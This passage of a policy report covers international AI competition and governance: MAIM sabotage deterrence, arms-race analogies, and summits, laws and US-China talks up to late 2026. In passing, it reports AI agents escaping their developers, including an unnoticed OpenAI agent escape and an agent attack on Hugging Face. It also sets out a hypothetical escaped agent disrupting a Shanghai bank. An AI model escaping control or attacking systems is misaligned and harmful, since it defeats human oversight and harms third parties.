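- insiders or hackers secretly damage the training, so that the finished model disappoints;
- open cyberattacks shut down a data centre's cooling or power;
- missiles hit the data centre;
- states threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also think burying data centres would be too slow and expensive to be a good defence, and would still leave them open to hackers and disloyal staff. In their view MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, though governments should make it safer. They recommend agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what goes on inside. They also want states to agree not to fortify the sites, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences.

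The threat of sabotage would change states' incentives to race even if they didn't trust each other or share a fear of AI. Suppose a state expects a payoff of 6 from racing alone, but only 1 if its rival sabotages the project. If mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone becomes the worse option once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 60 per cent.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to punish an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before anything has happened, judging from outside when an ordinary training run has become a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba, and a visible surge in a rival's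 AI could make leaders equally desperate.

Sabotage can delay a weapons programme, but it can also convince the targeted state that it needs the weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues point to Stuxnet, a computer worm that broke roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret and more determined weapons programme.

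Secret sabotage also makes a poor threat, because a state can't be deterred by something it never notices. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that each side should make its general readiness to sabotage well known, even if particular attacks stay secret. This would help with deterrence, but it would also make false accusations more likely. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as useful cover for an attacker, but a government could also blame a rival for a bug in its own software.

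Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), foresee a worse problem if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. States would then have only the threat of missiles left, which would be dangerously unstable. AI projects could well become that resistant, since AI that finds software flaws can also help fix them. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep improving their cyberattacks for this reason, but that would start another race.

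Since the strategy came out in March 2025, neither government has admitted to sabotaging the other's AI projects, and companies in both countries have released much stronger models. The evidence so far fits two explanations. Perhaps no project has yet alarmed a rival enough to provoke sabotage, or perhaps the threat doesn't exist.

### Is it an arms race?

Scholars who object to the term "arms race" do so mostly because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. A missile is useful only for fighting or threatening, so one side's gain is usually the other's loss, but an AI model that helps a Chinese hospital find tumours takes nothing from an American hospital. According to The Washington Times (2025), even Wright said in March 2025 that he hated calling the competition an "AI arms race", because AI could help all nations discover drugs. He also said it had huge offensive and defensive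 military uses.

Coming first may matter less than people expect. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that past general-purpose technologies gave most power to the countries that spread them through their whole economy, which took decades and many trained workers. If AI follows that pattern, having the best model a few months before other countries is worth little.

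Scholars in Hatz's review accept that a race for AI technology can include an arms race in its military uses. The general objection would also fail if AI began to improve itself so fast that a short lead became permanent. People who expect a single winner have this scenario in mind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks them to specify which abilities a country must lead in, by how much, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances would still matter a lot in any war.

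In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), AI researcher Katja Grace offered a better analogy, comparing AI developers to people on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Anyone who runs may get there first, but may also break the ice under everyone. Her analogy is close to the shared-danger game, in which going slowly can be in a player's own interest.

### When fear restrains racers, and when it doesn't

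Ronald Reagan's presidency is probably the best evidence that fear can slow an arms race. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Two years later he and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and in 1987 they agreed to scrap a class of missiles, though Gorbachev's need to cut military spending probably mattered more than fear in reaching that agreement. Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons had also led him to announce a vast missile defence programme in March 1983, which Soviet leaders saw as an attempt to make a nuclear war winnable.

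Some of the people most worried about AI have started companies to build it. In a May 2015 email, later made public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", and they founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 former OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic. Fear of AI thus led to the founding of two of the leading competitors in the race, although both have done a lot of safety research and others might have built the same technology without them.

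In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries. He wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could use part of its lead to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China won't attack first and that an American government with a lead would choose to slow down. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

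The strategy depends on a government changing its mind when its advantage is greatest, and nuclear history is discouraging. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from building a bomb, yet only one Manhattan Project scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the bomb to explain how states adopt a dangerous technology and then can't give it up. People credit nuclear weapons with making wars rarer, which makes the long-run danger easy to ignore.

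In a single essay in September 2026, Dario Amodei warned both that AI might escape human control and that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should expect the US to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else. A government can consistently hold both fears, but the first is a reason to slow down and the second is a reason to speed up, so it still has to decide which danger is greater.

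One response is to manage AI risks through ordinary policy, as *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* recommends. The paper argues that this supports longer-lasting cooperation than identifying threats does. Tests and incident reports, for example, don't require anyone to name an enemy. But ordinary policy tends to move slowly, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years don't think there is time for it.

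Rendall and colleagues put more hope in joint safety research, which could succeed even if talks on limits fail. Such research would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. The United States had a similar interest in the safety of other countries' nuclear weapons, since an accidental launch would have threatened Americans too. According to Hatz, Ding found from that history that simple safety ideas are easier to share than complex ones, because sharing complex ones takes technical cooperation, which exposes secrets and so depends on trust. Developers could probably exchange ways of testing models fairly soon, but would be much slower to show each other how their best systems work.

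## What have states agreed on AI since the warnings began?

Governments have reached at least fifteen notable agreements and declarations on AI since the spring of 2023. Two of them create law, and none limits how capable a model anyone may build. In the table, an agreement counts as limiting something only if it restricts that thing or promises to do so.

| Instrument | Date | Parties | Binding? | What it limits |
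|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct | October 2023 | G7 | No | Neither |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | No | Neither |
| Political Declaration on military AI | November 2023 | More than 50 countries, led by the United States, without China | No | Military use, through general principles |
| Seoul Declaration and company commitments | May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU; 16 companies at first | No | Development, by company promise only |
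| EU AI Act | In force August 2024; duties on the largest models from August 2025 | 27 EU members | Yes, as EU law | Conditions for selling large models, but no ceiling on development |
| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | Signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States | Yes, for those that ratify | Neither |
| Lima understanding | November 2024 | United States and China | No | Military use: nuclear decisions |
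| Paris statement | February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain | No | Neither |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Created August 2025; first Dialogue July 2026 | Open to all UN members | No | Neither |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI | February 2026 | 35 countries, without the United States or China | No | Military use, through general principles |
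| Delhi declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No | Neither |
| Washington understanding | September 2026 | United States and China | No | Neither |
| Finnish and Norwegian declaration | Autumn 2026 | More than 20 countries | No | Neither, though it calls for mandatory requirements before release |
| Shenzhen understanding | November 2026 | United States and China, in the American account | No | Military use: major operations |
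| Decision to draft rules on autonomous weapons | November 2026 | Parties to a UN weapons convention | Undecided | Military use, once there is a text |

### Four summits and a dialogue

At Rishi Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, governments including China and the United States signed a declaration that frontier models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This is probably the strongest statement about the danger of AI that both countries have signed. The signatories promised to study the risks together and to write their own policies. The summit also commissioned the safety report that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

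The Seoul summit the following May came closest to a limit on development. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model they couldn't keep below that level. But the companies set the levels themselves and judge whether they have reached them. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to work on shared thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris statement contained none.

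The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. JD Vance objected to excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

A year later in Delhi, both the United States and China signed a declaration that dealt mostly with access to AI, economic growth and voluntary projects. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI. He evidently saw no conflict between that position and the declaration, which shows how little the declaration required of its signatories.

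Between the Bletchley and Delhi AI summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled while language about catastrophe became less prominent. Part of the increase came from inviting more countries, since India wanted poorer countries to have a larger role. Even so, the summits don't support the idea that more alarming language gets more countries to agree.

The G7's voluntary code for AI developers is called the Hiroshima Process only because Japan held the group's 2023 summit in that city. In it, the member states ask companies to test their models, report incidents and protect model weights from theft.

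The UN's Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva in July 2026, has the widest membership but the least power. Its founding resolution excludes military AI and provides for a summary by the two chairs, so governments didn't have to negotiate a text.

### Binding law and its exemptions

The Council of Europe wrote the first treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. The treaty requires AI systems to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed in September 2024 under Joe Biden.

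Three exemptions leave most of the dangers in this debate outside the treaty. It does not cover national defence. Countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A laboratory could therefore train a model that its own staff considered dangerous without coming under the treaty, at least until testing affected people outside the laboratory.

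The EU's AI Act deals directly with the largest models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then:

- notify the European Commission within two weeks;
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft.

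Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer of large models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the market.

These duties apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. But the Act mostly does not apply to models never offered in Europe or to military systems. It also allows a developer that meets its conditions to train a model of any size.

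### Lima and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about export restrictions, and no second round followed.

Six months later, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a commitment both governments published. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's was new. Neither China nor the United States had to change any known practice, and neither can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance.

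Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 for the first of his three meetings with Xi that year before December. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said during the visit that the two countries would start talking about AI and about keeping the strongest models away from non-state groups. The leaders also agreed to build what Chinese officials call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The term "strategic stability" comes from nuclear theory, where it means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Xi uses it for the whole relationship, including trade, so the phrase is weak evidence that either leader was comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

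### The channel agreed in Washington

The US and China held their AI talks within trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) mentions AI only in one sentence at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

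Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents. He wanted them to share an understanding of the main risks, and named runaway agents and non-state groups, including those in cyberspace. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) adds that he expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen about two months later.

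Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced the dialogue and the channel when it ended. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, from CBS News (2026), reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

They described the deal in slightly different words. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, calls it AI throughout. The accounts diverged further after the Shenzhen meeting in November:

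| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human role, Shenzhen | A human takes part in military decisions and any major operation | AI always stays under human control; no mention of armed forces |
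| Global rules | Opposed | The UN should have the central role |

The different names matter little for a telephone line, but a treaty that covered only superintelligence as the researchers define it would apply to hardly any existing system.

Trump made clear that the channel did not commit him to regulation. According to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), he intended to "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the summit.

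Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes and disrupts payments at a bank in Shanghai. Chinese investigators trace the attack to American servers and have to decide within hours whether it is the start of a conflict. Through the channel, American officials could say that it was an accident, explain how to stop the agent and report when they had shut it down. But a government that had attacked on purpose could say the same thing, so the message would help only if China could check some of it.

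American officials can also report only what they know. OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice its agent's escape in July, and during that week officials could not have reported it through the channel unless the victim had raised the alarm.

Another reason for modest expectations is that a government can decline to answer a working line during a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

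As of 17 November, neither the United States nor China had said publicly who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz had noted in September that it was also unclear which incidents were serious enough to report.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

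Bessent set out American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that none of this commits either country to slow down.

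On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi still met three days later. A China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), had already complained that Washington was calling for cooperation on AI while limiting technology exports to China.

Only the American account of the meeting includes its most striking result, an agreement on military AI. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

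The version that covers every military decision would bar a drone from choosing and attacking a single truck on its own, while the version that covers only the launch of a major operation would let a commander order an offensive and leave thousands of later choices to software. The word "involved" is also vague. If a system proposes 180 targets an hour, one officer who approves them all has 20 seconds for each, and is involved in every decision without having time to examine any of them.

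Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control", a phrase he had used in his 2023 initiative. The article does not mention military decisions, whereas after the Lima meeting both governments published the nuclear commitment.

China may consider the Shenzhen understanding part of its general formula, or Bessent may have made an informal exchange sound firmer than it was. The presidents issued no joint text that would settle the question. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

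It is also unclear whether the dialogue due by November took place. Bessent travelled to Shenzhen, where he had said officials would discuss AI risks and the channel. Afterwards he described an agreement between the presidents, and the Chinese account covered Xi's remarks. Neither mentioned a session of the dialogue, and neither government appears to have announced one since. Officials probably discussed AI around the summit, and their governments may have counted that as the promised exchange. A formal session may also have been delayed until December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

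### Autonomous weapons

The day after Bessent's interview, governments meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The treaty also contains the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Its members had discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years, and any one of them could have blocked the talks because they decide by consensus.

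Experts now have two years to write a text on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, will leave office with negotiators only starting on a draft.

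A large majority of governments have wanted faster progress on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, North Korea and Belarus against. But the resolution can't bind the countries that are building the weapons.

Even a binding agreement might restrict little. In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. It has since described the weapons that states should prohibit as ones that nobody can stop once started and that keep learning on their own. Few armies would want such weapons, for the same reason that few wanted launchers fixed to the seabed.

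### What moved governments?

The strongest evidence that warnings about catastrophe influenced policy comes from 2023. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the public account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". The statement on extinction came out six days later, and on 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit. He chose the safety of frontier AI as its subject, which was the signatories' main concern, and the Bletchley Declaration adopted some of their language.

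The release of ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, though, and Sunak was looking for a role for Britain after it left the EU. He might have held an AI summit even if nobody had warned of extinction, but its agenda would probably have been different, perhaps more like those of the later meetings in Paris and Delhi.

The warnings explain much less about the American-Chinese talks of 2026. On 14 September Trump publicly called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, yet he was still willing to make a limited deal, and 11 days later his government announced a channel for AI incidents. Guterres had called for such contacts on 16 September, but American and Chinese officials had been planning to talk since May. Yvette Cooper's essay also came out after the Beijing summit.

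Cyber risk fits the timing better. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but limited its release because the model was skilled at finding software flaws. That month Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large American banks to discuss the danger. The Beijing summit came about five weeks later, and in September Bessent named cyberspace among his reasons for the new channel.

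Both governments have a reason to talk because they fear criminals will use AI to rob their banks. But Bessent saw AI's usefulness for cyberattacks as a reason to race as well as to negotiate. After Shenzhen, he told CNBC that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

The July attack on Hugging Face shaped the deal by giving officials a case to discuss, and they set up a channel for incidents of that kind. Before then, an agent that escaped its developer and attacked another company was mostly a scenario in research papers. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management instead of the agents and said laboratories must answer for what they build. He did not treat the attack as an argument for limits on development.

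Trade bargaining explains the venue and the timing. Bessent and He were already meeting about tariffs, and a truce in the trade dispute was due to expire on 10 November. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that Bessent presented the AI plans alongside two new councils, for trade and investment, and tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. Leaders like to have something to announce after a summit, and an AI dialogue requires smaller concessions than a tariff cut. But this doesn't explain why they chose AI over other subjects that would also have required few concessions.

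Military risk best explains the understandings in Lima and Shenzhen. American and Chinese officers both have reason to fear software that escalates a crisis faster than people can respond. But American policy already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the United States gave up little.

Cyber risk and the July incident probably did most to put AI on the agenda in 2026, and the trade talks gave officials a chance to act on it. This judgement is tentative, because politicians don't always give their real reasons and several causes arose within six months. The nuclear comparison may still have influenced the result. Journalists and some officials likened the channel to a Cold War hotline, and negotiators who need an idea quickly tend to choose a familiar one.

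The next year could help show whether trade is what sustains the AI channel. If the truce collapses and officials keep using the channel, trade was probably not the reason it lasted. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts already expect the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal to strain relations.

### Why hotlines come before limits

A hotline is useful to a government even if it completely distrusts the other side, because the government can send a warning when that suits it and ignore any message it doesn't believe. A limit on development helps only if the rival obeys it too. The two countries could agree on a hotline so easily because it leaves their reasons to race unchanged.

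Each country will also know whether the other answered a call, whereas inspectors don't yet have all the tools they need to check a limit on AI training.

Principles about military decisions are also easier to agree on because a president commands the armed forces and can promise how they will behave, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. Trump would need new domestic rules to bind those companies, which he has opposed. A formal treaty would also need 67 votes in the Senate, while two delegations can agree on a telephone line in a weekend.

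People who favour binding rules disagree about whether these small steps help. Contact between officials can create habits and shared definitions that later negotiators need, but it can also let leaders claim progress and put off harder decisions. The Cold War hotline came nine years before the first cap on American and Soviet missile launchers, and many other things changed in between, so either side can cite it.

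### Proposals for binding limits

The 2025 call for AI red lines urged governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, no government appears to have opened formal negotiations on one. The campaign's suggestions included bans on mass surveillance, AI control of nuclear weapons, systems that copy themselves without permission, and AI that poses as a human, but it didn't insist on a particular list.

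Some of these would be harder to agree on than others. China and the United States have already accepted the nuclear rule in principle, while a ban on mass surveillance would restrict something many governments already do. Self-copying systems fall in between. No government wants an AI that spreads by itself, but officials would need a test to distinguish it from ordinary software that makes backups, and companies would have to let somebody run it.

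In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The prohibition would put the burden of proof on developers. Critics object that nobody can prove such a system safe without building something close to it, so the ban would be permanent in practice. Supporters could reply that a permanent ban is right if safety can't be shown.

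*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turns that aim into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a group of countries in banning AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, where inspectors could monitor it. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the limit, so smaller hidden clusters would matter little.

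But 16 chips fit in two ordinary servers, so the inspectors would have to track equipment at many universities and small companies that do not intend to build superintelligence. The draft's weakness is that governments would accept such intrusive inspections only if they were already convinced of the danger.

In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, proposed a conditional treaty. Countries would agree in advance to stop the most dangerous training, but only if their AI safety institutes judged that loss of control was near. Leaders who doubt the danger could sign because they would expect the condition never to be met. Countries would still have to agree on who makes the judgement, and the institutes belong to governments that might not want them to reach that conclusion.

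The American government is the main opponent of all these plans. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His officials argue that under such rules the United States would lose its lead and foreign bodies would gain power over American companies. Parts of the industry also oppose regulation. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favour strict AI laws.

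China has not proposed a ceiling on training either, though its position is easier to mistake for support. A foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the UN should have a central role in governing AI and that China would keep talking to Washington, Xinhua reported. Beijing might see a ceiling set while American companies lead much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. Many developing countries, which want access to AI first, would also hesitate to sign.

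Governments and companies each say the other could act. Bessent told CNBC in September the laboratories were free to slow down at any time. Two days after the interview appeared, the heads of several AI companies went to the Security Council and asked governments for common standards.
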